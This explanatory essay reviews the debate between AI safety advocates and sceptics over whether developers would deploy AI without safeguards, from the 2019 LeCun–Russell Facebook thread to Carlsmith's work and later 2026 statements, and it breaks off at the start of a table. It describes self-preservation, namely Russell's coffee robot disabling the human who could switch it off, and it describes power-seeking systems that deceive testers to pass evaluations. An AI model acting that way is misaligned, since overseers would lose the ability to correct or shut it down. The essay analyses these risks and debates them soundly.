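# Would Anyone Build AI Without Safeguards? The Recurring Dispute Between AI Safety Advocates and Sceptics

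## The 2019 debate and the pattern it shows

Participants in the debate over the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have repeated the same short exchange since at least 2016. Safety advocates warn that advanced AI could cause catastrophe without unusual effort to prevent it, and that it might destroy humanity if it lacks the right safeguards. Sceptics ask why anyone would build it without them. They doubt the danger mainly because they expect developers, the companies and groups that train AI models, to add safeguards as a normal part of the work.

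A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, summarised the exchange in those two lines after reading a debate that several prominent AI researchers held on Facebook in autumn 2019. The commenter had seen the same pattern in earlier conversations and observed that both speakers agree on the need for safeguards. In the Facebook debate, the researchers gave reasons for both positions.

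A safeguard is anything meant to stop an AI system causing serious harm, from a test before release to an off switch. The people on Facebook mostly meant an extra term in the system's objective, which is the quantity that developers build or train it to maximise, such as games won or links clicked. The extra term might subtract points for injuring someone. Alignment means making a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. An instrumental goal is something a system pursues because it helps with almost any objective. The usual examples, in EA Forum's *Instrumental convergence thesis*, are self-preservation, keeping one's present goals and acquiring resources. Instrumental convergence is the expectation that many different systems would adopt these same goals.

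### The article and the coffee robot

The debate grew out of *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an opinion piece that Scientific American published on September 26, 2019. Yann LeCun, a professor of computer science at New York University and chief AI scientist at Facebook, wrote it with Anthony Zador, a professor of neuroscience at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory who appears in the thread as Tony.

LeCun and Zador argued that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The two went together in our primate ancestors because intelligence helped them win social rank and reproduce. But intelligence is only a means to a goal, they argued, and the survival instinct came from natural selection. AI systems never went through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. LeCun and Zador cited intelligent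 animals that show little interest in power, such as female Asian elephants, which cooperate without clear hierarchies, and orangutans, which live mostly alone. They did expect AI to cause harm, because armies would use it as a weapon and employers would replace workers with it, and they feared that talk of a robot takeover would distract people from both.

LeCun posted the article on his Facebook page, and the argument took place in the comments. Pace (2019) collected the comments in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A second copy, Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio*, includes a few exchanges that Pace left out.

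Elliot Olds, a commenter, raised the first objection. He wrote that people who worry about AI think power and survival are useful for almost any goal, not that AI inherits a lust for power. An AI system trying to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down, because a shutdown would end the earnings. Olds added that this would happen "unless we do something special to counteract this". The advocate's warning therefore allowed for a safeguard from the start, but one that someone still had to supply.

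Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, whose AI textbook is one of the most widely used, then made the point with a toy example. He described a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent makes a series of choices whose results are partly random. The agent earns reward only for fetching coffee. A human in the model has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best strategy for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button, because the agent can't fetch coffee once it has been switched off. Russell stressed that he had not put hatred or a survival instinct into the model, and he called the result "a simple mathematical observation".

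### LeCun's five replies

Yoshua Bengio asked LeCun to respond. Bengio was a professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, and he had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep neural networks. LeCun replied with a numbered list:

1. The robot's interest in self-preservation ends when it has delivered the coffee, and then people can turn it off.
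2. One would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms.
3. One would have to be "rather incompetent" to leave out a way of adding new terms later, when the machine misbehaves in some way that nobody foresaw. Education and law do this job for humans.
4. Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and its size and its needs leave it open to physical attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
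5. A second machine with the sole purpose of neutralising the first would win every time, given similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

He treated these as successive lines of defence. Terms in the objective would prevent the bad behaviour, and if they somehow failed, the rest of the list would prevent a catastrophe. Elsewhere in the thread, in the copy published by Parlons Futur, he explained the appeal to physics. Heat limits how much computation fits into a given volume, and energy use and the speed of light limit communication, so a smarter machine has to be bigger and use more power, which makes it easier to attack.

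LeCun also had a personal grievance, because Russell had told Vanity Fair that people had explained instrumental convergence to him "in very simple terms". LeCun answered that he understood the argument perfectly well, but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people are clever enough to design super-intelligent machines and foolish enough to give them objectives with no safeguards. His reply assumes that people able to build such a machine would also be able to make it safe, or would at least have the sense to try.

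Zador questioned whether switching off the human was the best solution in Russell's example. He argued that a robot that was not all-powerful would run a serious risk by killing people, since they might retaliate or build protector robots, while an all-powerful one would have endless other ways to survive, such as putting a forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that pressing the button was the best solution in the model as he had defined it, and that changing the model did not refute him. He added that people should also want to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. Zador later pointed out that 642 and −638 are a valid answer if the task is to find two numbers that add up to 4, but hardly anyone would pick them. Russell's claim was about what follows from a certain kind of objective with nothing else added, whereas Zador's was about how often the real world would look like that.

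LeCun then made the sceptics' case by comparing Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people. They would, he wrote, but "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?"

### "Why would we do this?"

Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, took up the same question in a milder tone. She wrote that it would be odd to give a system the goal of fetching coffee and the ability to kill people without also giving it priorities that rank a human life above a cup of coffee. She granted that a misaligned coffee robot would be easy to build and that alignment was still a research challenge, but she asked why anyone would build such a robot. She expected people to consider alignment when they designed future machines.

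Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, answered that Russell of course wanted aligned AI too. But Mallah argued that an objective needs more caveats than anyone can add one by one, and that people have strong economic reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

Russell's answer was blunter, "That's what we are doing, all the time." In what he called the standard model of AI, engineers treat the objective as fixed and known, and build a machine to optimise it. He gave three examples. Social media systems choose what to show to maximise clicks. Photo-labelling systems minimise total error, a measure that may treat a deeply insulting label as no worse than a trivial mistake. Fossil fuel companies, though not machines, maximise profit. Russell saw no hope of working out the right values in advance and installing them, so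 he wanted developers to give up fixed objectives. He proposed systems that stay uncertain about what people want and avoid actions that might hurt them, an approach Bengio said he liked.

Bengio then tried to sum up the debate as he understood it. LeCun and Zador thought people would be stupid to build a wish for dominance into AI. Russell had replied that nobody needs to build it in, because dangerous behaviour can arise from imperfect alignment and from instrumental goals. Russell had also answered the argument that people would program in protective rules. He said a gap would always remain between the rules and what people want, and a powerful enough system could exploit it, as powerful corporations do when they act legally but immorally.

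Bengio thought the dispute came down to whether people can handle misalignment. He was not sure they can, though he thought it reasonable to believe they will. He also suspected that the two sides wanted different levels of certainty, and that LeCun and Zador might accept a 99.9 percent chance of success while Russell might not, with humanity at stake. Zador agreed with much of this summary, including that alignment is an unsolved problem, but he still thought killer robots were a distraction from more serious issues.

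### The quarrel over click-throughs

LeCun agreed that designing good objectives is hard, and argued that people need a way to change them quickly when problems surface. He gave his employer, Facebook, as an example. He wrote that it had stopped maximising click-throughs several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. It had also limited the spread of clickbait and favoured posts that friends shared, he wrote. Nobody else in the thread confirmed or disputed these changes.

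Russell thought the example proved his case. Facebook had stopped because it had chosen the wrong objective. Capable engineers had given the wrong goal to a platform that was not very intelligent but was very powerful, since it reached billions of people for hours every day. Russell was glad that they could reset the objective, but he assumed the new one was fixed too. He also pointed out that the system belonged to a corporation with its own fixed objective, profit, so the public could not switch it off.

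LeCun found the story unremarkable. He argued that when bad side effects appear, people take measures against them, in business and government as much as in software. His examples were early jetliners, which lost wings, and early cars, which had no seat belts.

Both men were describing the same events, in which a competent company ran a powerful system on an objective it later judged to be wrong, and then changed the objective. Russell emphasised the error, while LeCun emphasised the correction. The example counts against the idea that only stupid people deploy a badly chosen objective. It is weaker evidence about catastrophe, because Facebook's engineers could change the system throughout, and neither man offered any measure of the harm done in the meantime.

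LeCun had written that threats to humanity's existence "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell asked whether anyone had designed climate change. Fossil fuel companies had pursued profit, and the damage to the atmosphere was an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the decision-makers. He added that pollution is at least fairly easy to measure and tax, whereas it is very hard to put a price on a system that manipulates what people want and believe.

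LeCun saw such cases as problems of law and economics that had nothing to do with AI as such. He expected machines to be much easier to control than people or companies, since engineers can rewrite a machine's objective directly but can only influence a person's from outside. Bengio agreed that machines would be easier to control but thought future systems might be clever enough to foil attempts to set their objectives. LeCun proposed building equally powerful AI to set them, and compared the idea to a known technique in which one neural network judges the output of another. Bengio answered that such judges tend to be biased and that much research remained to be done.

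LeCun also thought the discussion was premature. He wrote that the systems of 2019 learned an objective in training and then carried out their task without pursuing anything, and that nobody had a good design for an autonomous machine that could invent new strategies in the real world. Until someone had the beginnings of one, he thought, the debaters were "arguing about the sex of angels". Russell did not think he needed a design, because his objection applied to any system that optimises a fixed objective, however it does so.

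### Four questions in one

Near the end, LeCun listed what he thought everyone could accept. Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so whenever bad effects emerge. People should also have an easy way to train a system's objective by interacting with it, somewhat as parents teach children. On this account, both sides had wanted safeguards all along. The remaining disagreement, he suggested, was over the risk of accidentally producing a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had a bad objective people could not modify.

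The agreement did not end the dispute, which dated back to at least 2016. In a Facebook post that February, LeCun compared dangerous AI to a car with no brakes and an engine that nobody can turn off. Muehlhauser (2016), a former executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, answered in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* that he knew of no one who feared a malevolent machine. The concern, he wrote, was that a machine could harm people incidentally while pursuing instrumental goals. The argument resumed at the Munk Debate, a public debate on AI, where LeCun suggested, according to *Munk AI debate*, that there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem. It also resumed on Twitter. In the discussion around *transcript and brief response to twitter conversation*, one participant traced the disagreement to differing views on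 how much warning people would get and how reliably companies like Meta, Facebook's parent, would stop.

In the 2019 thread, "Why would anyone build it without safeguards?" covers at least four questions, though it sounds like a single question about whether developers are fools. Someone can be confident about one of the four and doubtful about another.

The debate was partly about whether developers would know how to build safeguards. LeCun thought that simple terms in the objective would easily prevent the behaviour Russell described. Russell and Mallah thought that nobody could write down everything that matters. If Russell and Mallah are right, even a careful developer who wants a safeguard may fail to build one that works.

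A developer also has to notice that a safeguard is missing or has stopped working. LeCun proposed updating the objective when bad effects emerge, which works only if people see those effects while they can still act. In his last comment in the thread, Bengio doubted that they always would. He wrote that as agents grow more powerful, they can more easily exploit a flawed objective and do more damage, which leaves little time to react.

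Another question is whether developers would accept the expense or delay of a safeguard that they know how to build and know they need. Mallah's remark about selling AI too early and Russell's remark about profit both concerned this question. LeCun answered that societies have long used laws, contracts and penalties to make companies behave.

Bengio asked how anyone could guarantee that nobody would release a dangerous system out of stupidity or, more likely, greed. Even if most people were careful, one person could still release such a system. LeCun proposed using defensive AI to deal with a rogue system, and compared it to a police force with jurisdiction over machines but not people.

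## The sceptics' case that safeguards come with normal engineering

People who expect developers to add safeguards as a matter of course disagree about how capable AI will become. Some doubt that present methods can produce a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity. Others expect AI to transform the world but still think a catastrophe is unlikely. Each advance in AI weakens the argument from limited capability, and those who rely on good engineering instead need an argument that holds however capable AI becomes.

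Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur and author who lectures at Stanford University, has argued that AI may already have reached something like artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human ability across most tasks. Yet in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, a September 2026 podcast interview with Yascha Mounk, he compared the threat of extinction by AI to that of hostile aliens landing tomorrow. He considered extinction by AI a product of science fiction, unlike biological warfare, which he saw as a real threat. Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, expects AI to bring a revolution at least as big as the Industrial Revolution and much faster. Mounk published his interview with Williams in November 2026 as *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*.

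LeCun has doubts of both kinds. In a lecture in April 2026 he called large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, essentially a dead end on the way to human-like intelligence. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) also records his estimate that within five years researchers might at best be convinced that they are on a good path. But in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with James Manyika of Google, he said he has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain, and added that "we will still be their boss". Since he expects machines to become that capable, his confidence about the long run must come from the way people will build them.

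### Pinker: the disasters refute themselves

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard University, called the usual AI disaster stories "self-refuting" in his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. In one story, an AI system told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. In another, a system told to make paper clips turns all reachable matter, including people, into paper clips. In his view, these stories require designers gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine but idiotic enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and a machine brilliant enough to transmute elements and rewire brains but dim enough to wreak havoc by misunderstanding a simple request.

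His complaint about the machine depends on a view of what intelligence is. He argued that engineers cannot forget to install the ability to choose an action that best satisfies conflicting goals, because that ability is intelligence. So is the ability to work out what a speaker means in context. On this view, a system that pursued paper clips and ignored everything else would not be intelligent.

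Pinker had other reasons for doubting a sudden takeover. Like LeCun, he thought people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. He argued that a machine would have to gather knowledge by dealing with the world one domain at a time, at the pace of physical events, and so could not become all-knowing by running faster. It would also remain "an impotent brain in a vat" unless people worked to connect it to the world. He advised against building a malevolent, tamper-proof Doomsday Computer. Ordinary AI, he wrote, is like any other technology in that engineers develop it in steps, design it to satisfy several conditions, test it before use and keep adjusting it. He credited this approach with cutting accident deaths by more than 95 percent from their peaks.

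Pinker used the same reasoning against Russell in January 2019, several months before the Facebook debate. Phil Torres had criticised Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now* for listing Russell among the experts unworried by AI. Pinker replied in a letter, which the biologist Jerry Coyne posted on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. He said he respected Russell as a researcher but accused him of a "two-step" common among people who spread fear of AI, in which they imagine an outlandish technology without obvious safeguards and then announce that it must have safeguards. "Well, yes; that's the point," Pinker wrote. He argued that nobody would build a machine with the single goal of making paper clips, because no complex technology serves one goal at any cost, and that even his food processor had a safety guard. He also noted that Russell had listed five ways people would manage the risks, and took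 the list as a reason to think the fears were ill-conceived.

The two-step complaint is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the paper clip machine as a forecast, but it is weaker against a thought experiment meant to show what a safeguard has to do. Both men agreed that the machine needs a safeguard. Pinker concluded that engineers would therefore supply one. A food processor fits that conclusion well, because everyone knows what the blade can do and a guard is easy to check.

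Pinker's argument extends to advanced AI only if tests reveal the dangerous faults and developers run those tests before they hand over control. The machine must also act on its understanding of what people want. But Pinker himself wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", and by that distinction a machine could understand a request perfectly and have no inclination to honour its spirit. Skill at balancing conflicting goals protects people only if their welfare is among the goals. Developers have to put it there and check that the machine has adopted it, so the argument depends mainly on their engineering and tests.

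Pinker's description of the technology is also dated. In 2019 he called each AI system an idiot savant with little ability to leap to problems outside its design. LeCun, a critic of current systems, acknowledged in his 2026 lecture that they write code, pass the bar exam and win at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He also said that everybody in the field now talks about agents, AI systems that take a series of actions by themselves. People have begun to give AI systems the connections to the world that Pinker's brain in a vat lacked.

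### LeCun: turbojets and guardrails

Since 2019, LeCun has answered safety advocates with an analogy with aviation, in two versions that support different conclusions. In 2023 he told the BBC, as TechSpot reported, that worrying about the safety of human-level AI was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. In this version, the question comes too early. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from the same year, he moved the date to 1960 and imagined people building the first transatlantic jet, skipping the tests, putting a thousand passengers aboard and hoping it doesn't blow up. He said that would be stupid, and that nobody will build superintelligent AI that way either. Anyone can think of hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail, but designing a reliable one takes expertise, and airliners needed decades of fine-tuning.

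This is an argument for iterative engineering, which means making a technology safe by building it, watching it fail and correcting it. Stanford University (2025) quoted its aeronautics professor Kochenderfer, who works on air traffic control and autonomous vehicles, describing aviation's history in much the same way. He said that the improvements came in small steps and involved both risk-taking and repeated testing. TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's interview that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error behind today's aviation safety.

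The same interview contains an example closer to AI, though LeCun didn't offer it as one. He said that Facebook's automatic systems had detected about 25 percent of hate speech five years earlier, and that the automatic share of removals had since risen to 95 percent. The early systems worked mostly for languages with plenty of training data, and the company didn't have moderators for every language, so much hate speech got through in some countries with ethnic conflict. Engineers found a fault in a working product and, by LeCun's figures, largely fixed it, but people lived with it for years.

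The turbojet comparison therefore holds for AI only if early failures are visible, small enough to survive, and similar enough to the later, larger ones that the lessons carry over. Developers also need time between the first working design and its wide use. According to *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, whose author once worked at an engineering firm, reliability engineering also usually requires engineers to understand exactly what a system should be doing in every situation they care about. The author saw no way to meet that requirement for an AGI told to found and run an innovative company.

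LeCun also proposes a design he calls objective-driven AI. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he promised systems that can learn, reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe". In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* (2025), he said he wanted systems that are safe by design, whereas companies rely on fine-tuning, a further round of training after the main one, to make language models behave.

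LeCun's *World Models* (2026), the slides for the Brown lecture, lay out the mechanism. The central part is a world model, a program that predicts what state the world will be in after a given action. The system would work through these steps:

1. It observes its surroundings and forms a summary of their current state.
2. It proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the state that would follow each one.
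3. A task objective scores how close the final state comes to what the user asked for.
4. Guardrail objectives score the predicted states for danger.
5. The system searches for a sequence that does well on all the scores, and then acts.

In mathematical terms, the system picks the actions a₀, a₁ and so on that minimise

C(sₙ) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(sₙ), where sₜ₊₁ = M(sₜ, aₜ).

M is the world model, s is a state, C is the cost of falling short of the task and G is the cost of breaching a guardrail. For Russell's coffee robot, G would be enormous in any state where a person is hurt, so the robot would choose a plan that risks leaving the coffee undelivered over one that includes switching off the human. For longer tasks, LeCun adds levels of planning, each with its own guardrails. On a trip from his New York office to Paris, a high level plans to reach the airport and a lower level plans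 to go down to the street and find a taxi.

The slides describe guardrails both as costs, which a large enough gain on the task can outweigh, and as constraints, which rule out an action whatever the gain. LeCun clearly wants constraints, since he told TIME that such a system could not, by construction, produce an output that violates its guardrails. He admitted that someone still has to design the guardrails, but thought this was easier than people think because it resembles writing laws for humans.

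Even a perfect constraint applies only to the states that the world model predicts, so if M does not predict an injury, G does not register it. The plan depends on a world model that is accurate in both common and unusual situations, and on guardrails that cover the harms that matter. It also depends on developers adopting the design, and most are building something else. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, a company founded on this approach. According to Observer, it raised $1.03 billion in early 2026, and LeCun told an audience in June that the payoff is "not going to happen next year".

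He is harsh about the agents that others are building. At Brown he said that almost none of them can predict the outcome of their actions, that this is a very bad way to produce an action, and that "it might be dangerous". He was describing danger from clumsiness, not from a machine wanting power. His criticism is still hard to reconcile with his 2019 question about cars without brakes, because by his own account a well-funded industry full of capable engineers is building agents without the part he considers essential to acting safely. He can reply that today's agents are too limited to cause a catastrophe and that their failures will teach people to build better ones. That reply depends on current systems being weak as well as on their makers being careful.

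### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton researcher Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor place the safeguards mostly outside the AI system. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they argue that this requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

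They argue that a new ability in a laboratory affects society only through a long chain of causes. Someone has to turn the ability into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change how they work. They restated the thesis that September in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that benefits and risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed, so companies, professions and governments have many chances to intervene. Many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, and it can't remove them by improving its own design. They concluded that controlling AI without aligning it is possible and "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

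Narayanan and Kapoor used medicine as an example. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors use AI, but the uses include low-risk tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect doctors to hand their decisions to ChatGPT, because malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation all stand in the way, and AI developers did not have to invent these safeguards.

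The argument covers misuse less well, as its authors recognise. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their account of the labour market but thought that cyberattacks and biological risks justified extraordinary measures, including limits on what companies may release. In their May 2026 reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they agreed that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before causing harm. Safety from misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on what they call resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from attacks. They thought ordinary policymaking could build that resilience but that governments had been reluctant to pay for it. They warned that governments that don't invest heavily will have to take extraordinary measures that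 are more burdensome and less effective.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) lean further in this direction in their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a research organisation called STABL on November 10. They still expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit how fast society transforms. They call existing institutions a source of stability that also needs "serious reforms", and they want a broad set of defences against AI risks, of which alignment is only one. They consider resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central. Most of the work they recommend remains undone, so their term "normal technology" should not be read as a claim that existing arrangements will cope.

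The sceptics' case holds only if people can still intervene after an AI system becomes capable of serious harm and before it causes any, and if institutions do so in time. The claim that risks arise at deployment also has to be roughly right. The July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face fits that claim poorly, because the OpenAI agents responsible were taking part in a test.

The sceptics themselves name another condition. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference keynote in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives. His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research and each generation builds a stronger successor. The 2025 newsletter had already acknowledged that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if recursive self-improvement happened. Kapoor and colleagues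 are testing for it. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. The team plans to repeat the trials as models improve.

### An unreliable product does not sell

Sceptics often add a business argument to the technical ones. Customers will not keep paying for a machine that misbehaves, so a company that wants revenue must make its systems dependable, whatever its directors believe about the risk of extinction. On this view, safeguards pay for themselves, and nobody has to rely on the developer's conscience.

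Some of the industry's behaviour fits this account. Narayanan and Kapoor saw companies turning from impressive models to useful products, and they reported that OpenAI sends engineers to work with the tractor maker John Deere and directly with farmers, on tasks such as personalised pesticide advice. Bad advice would ruin a crop and probably lose a customer. LeCun's new company is betting on the same commercial pressure. It promises in its slides that its agents will be "controllable and safe", and its intended markets include aerospace, health care and manufacturing. A buyer with a thousand sensors on a jet engine has little use for a system that behaves unpredictably.

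The pressure works when the buyer can see the fault and suffers from it, as a farmer with a dead crop does. But Hugging Face was the target of another company's agents, so it had no purchase to cancel. In other cases, the buyer may like the fault. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the harm done by sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them, which surprised most observers. A flattering product can sell very well. Reliability can also make a product less safe when the customer wants to do harm, because a dependable tool helps an attacker more than a faulty one.

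Finally, the argument assumes that a company earns more by being dependable than by being early. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had hoped to get developers to compete on safety, but in September 2026 he published an essay calling for a global slowdown. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes him warning that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom and saying he had become convinced in recent months that the risks call for more prudence. He has commercial interests, but he also runs one of the companies that this argument relies on to be careful.

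### The charge of regulatory capture

If competent developers would add safeguards anyway, sceptics have to explain why some of those developers warn of catastrophe. LeCun suspects regulatory capture, in which companies shape their industry's rules to protect themselves from rivals. On November 22, 2026, he wrote that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers" since GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, so that open models would become illegal and Amodei would stay in control. Open models, or open-weight models, are systems that anyone can download, run and modify. LeCun compared the supposed plan to the Ottoman Empire's restrictions on printing in Arabic script and called it "medieval obscurantism". NDTV reported the post and noted that historians dispute parts of the Ottoman story. It also quoted Amodei's July 2026 statement that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Amodei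 calls such models a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities, but worries that people could use more powerful ones for cyberattacks and biological attacks.

Unlike LeCun, who sees the warnings as strategic, other critics attribute them to vanity. Prospect's October 2026 essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes talk of extinction as part of a myth that the men who build AI are such geniuses that their creations must be dangerous. On this view, the warnings deserve little trust even if they are sincere.

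Anthropic sells access to models that it keeps closed, and strict rules on open models would hurt some of its competitors, so it is reasonable to suspect the company of trying to capture regulators. That motive explains less of what its staff say. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent, and his colleague Samuel Marks wrote that concern tends to rise with seniority. A plan to capture regulators does not obviously require employees to tell the public that their employer may kill everyone. LeCun has interests too, since he heads a company with a rival technology and advises a project that is building an open model.

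None of these motives settles whether the danger is real, because a self-serving warning can be true. The charge also weakens the rest of the sceptics' case, because an executive who would invent a threat to humanity to gain market share is hard to trust with an expensive safeguard that customers can't see. A sceptic who makes the charge therefore has to rely on markets, laws and professional codes to keep developers careful.

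LeCun's support for open models adds another requirement. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review led by Bengio, found that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models, and that nobody can recall these models after release. So even if the original developer was careful, everyone who later modifies the model has to leave the safeguards in place, or society's other defences have to hold against those who remove them.

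## The advocates' case that capable people will still build it unsafely

Safety advocates claim that ordinary, intelligent developers will sometimes put a dangerous AI system into use. They can still accept much of the sceptics' case, including that engineers test their products, customers avoid unreliable ones, and hardly anyone wants to die. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, attributes the dispute to sincere differences in assumptions rather than self-interest. He writes that many worried people have passed up fortunes, and that sceptics have far more interest in staying alive than in getting rich.

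Advocates describe five routes by which capable people could end up deploying such a system:

1. They believe that a safeguard works when it doesn't.
2. They see the risk and judge it worth taking.
3. They would bear little of the cost if things went wrong.
4. Most developers are careful, but one among many is reckless.
5. Someone wants power more than safety.

### Why anyone would deploy a misaligned system

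Joseph Carlsmith examined the sceptics' question at length while he worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with risks from AI. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report first released in 2021, Carlsmith (2022) considers AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how power over people would help those plans succeed. He asks what happens if a fault in such a system's objectives would lead it to seek power in ways its designers didn't intend. He compares such a system to an employee who steals from the company, as opposed to one who gives a bad presentation.

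He begins with reasons to expect safety. If engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stayed in the air, people would stop flying, so there would be few crashes. If house-cleaning robots killed cats, few people would buy them. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Anyone who makes something that could kill everybody also has a personal reason not to release it.

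Carlsmith accepts that these incentives work against systems that obviously misbehave. Even careless companies test their products and have little use for a machine that ignores instructions. He worries about systems that would perform well in tests but seek power later. After release, a system meets situations nobody tested it in and may gain new abilities. A system with long-term goals may also behave well during tests because it needs to pass them to gain influence. He thinks it may be much easier to build a useful system that passes the tests than one that is safe in all the situations it will meet.

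He describes the decision to deploy as a comparison of expected values, and stresses that this is only a toy model. As a formula, a developer deploys when

(1 − p) × A + p × M > W.

p is the developer's estimate of the probability that the system is misaligned. A is the value of deployment to the developer if the system is aligned, M is its value if the system is misaligned, and W is the value of the best alternative, such as more testing or a redesign.

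Sceptics expect p to be high when a system is dangerous, and M to be terrible for the developer. But p can be close to zero even for a misaligned system, if the tests are weak or the system has deceived the testers. A can be enormous, since it includes profit, national power, prestige, cures for diseases and the thrill of discovery. W shrinks if waiting lets a rival deploy first.

M can also look tolerable to a developer who expects to make money before anything goes wrong, or to contain the damage. M also leaves out most of the harm to other people, as an oil company's accounts leave out most of the harm from its emissions. Carlsmith admits the comparison with climate change is imperfect, because a large enough AI disaster would kill the developer as well. But each deployment may add only a little to that danger, and people have risked their lives for glory, victory and scientific discovery.

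Carlsmith illustrates the pull of a large A with an imaginary breed of chimpanzees engineered to be cleverer than people. The chimps will design vaccines and business strategies in exchange for food and entertainment, but in some circumstances they would seize power. At first, scientists keep them in a laboratory. Then a pandemic starts, and the chimps could quickly design a vaccine. Carlsmith expects the pressure to use them to become very hard to resist, even among people who understand the danger.

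The number of developers matters because their judgement and tolerance for risk will vary. If each of 50 developers had an independent 1 percent chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so is about 40 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Real developers are not independent, as Carlsmith notes, and if alignment turns out to be easy, nearly all of them will be safe. But far more than 50 people may be able to modify a powerful model. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who used a few hundred dollars of extra training to make an open model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

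Competition could make these problems worse, but Carlsmith doesn't treat a race to the bottom on safety as inevitable. Drug companies also gain from being first, yet he sees no such race in their industry, possibly because regulation, liability and market forces prevent one.

### Taking the risk knowingly

Carlsmith's career shows how someone can see the danger of AI and still help build it. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to work on the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and wrote that no developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He thought the only viable justification for trying is that someone else may build it anyway. He also thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, partly through its safety research, and he supported global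 limits on development. A commenter replied that the post read like a full justification for not taking the job.

Carlsmith later set out the reasoning with made-up numbers in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay from March 2026. He imagines two countries. If yours builds superintelligence first, the chance of extinction is 50 percent. If your rival does, it is 60 percent, and if neither rushes, it is 10 percent. You would therefore hold back if you trusted your rival to do the same, but you would have a strong reason to rush if you expected your rival to rush. A rival who thinks the danger is imaginary may rush whatever you do.

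*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns. Advocates can point out that his company kept building while he judged the safeguards inadequate. Sceptics can answer that he noticed the problem and called for restraint, as they expect competent people to do.

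### Carlsmith's probabilities

Carlsmith divided his argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. The labels in the table come from *What power seeking theorems do not show*, by the philosopher David Thorstad.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: people can build these powerful planning systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
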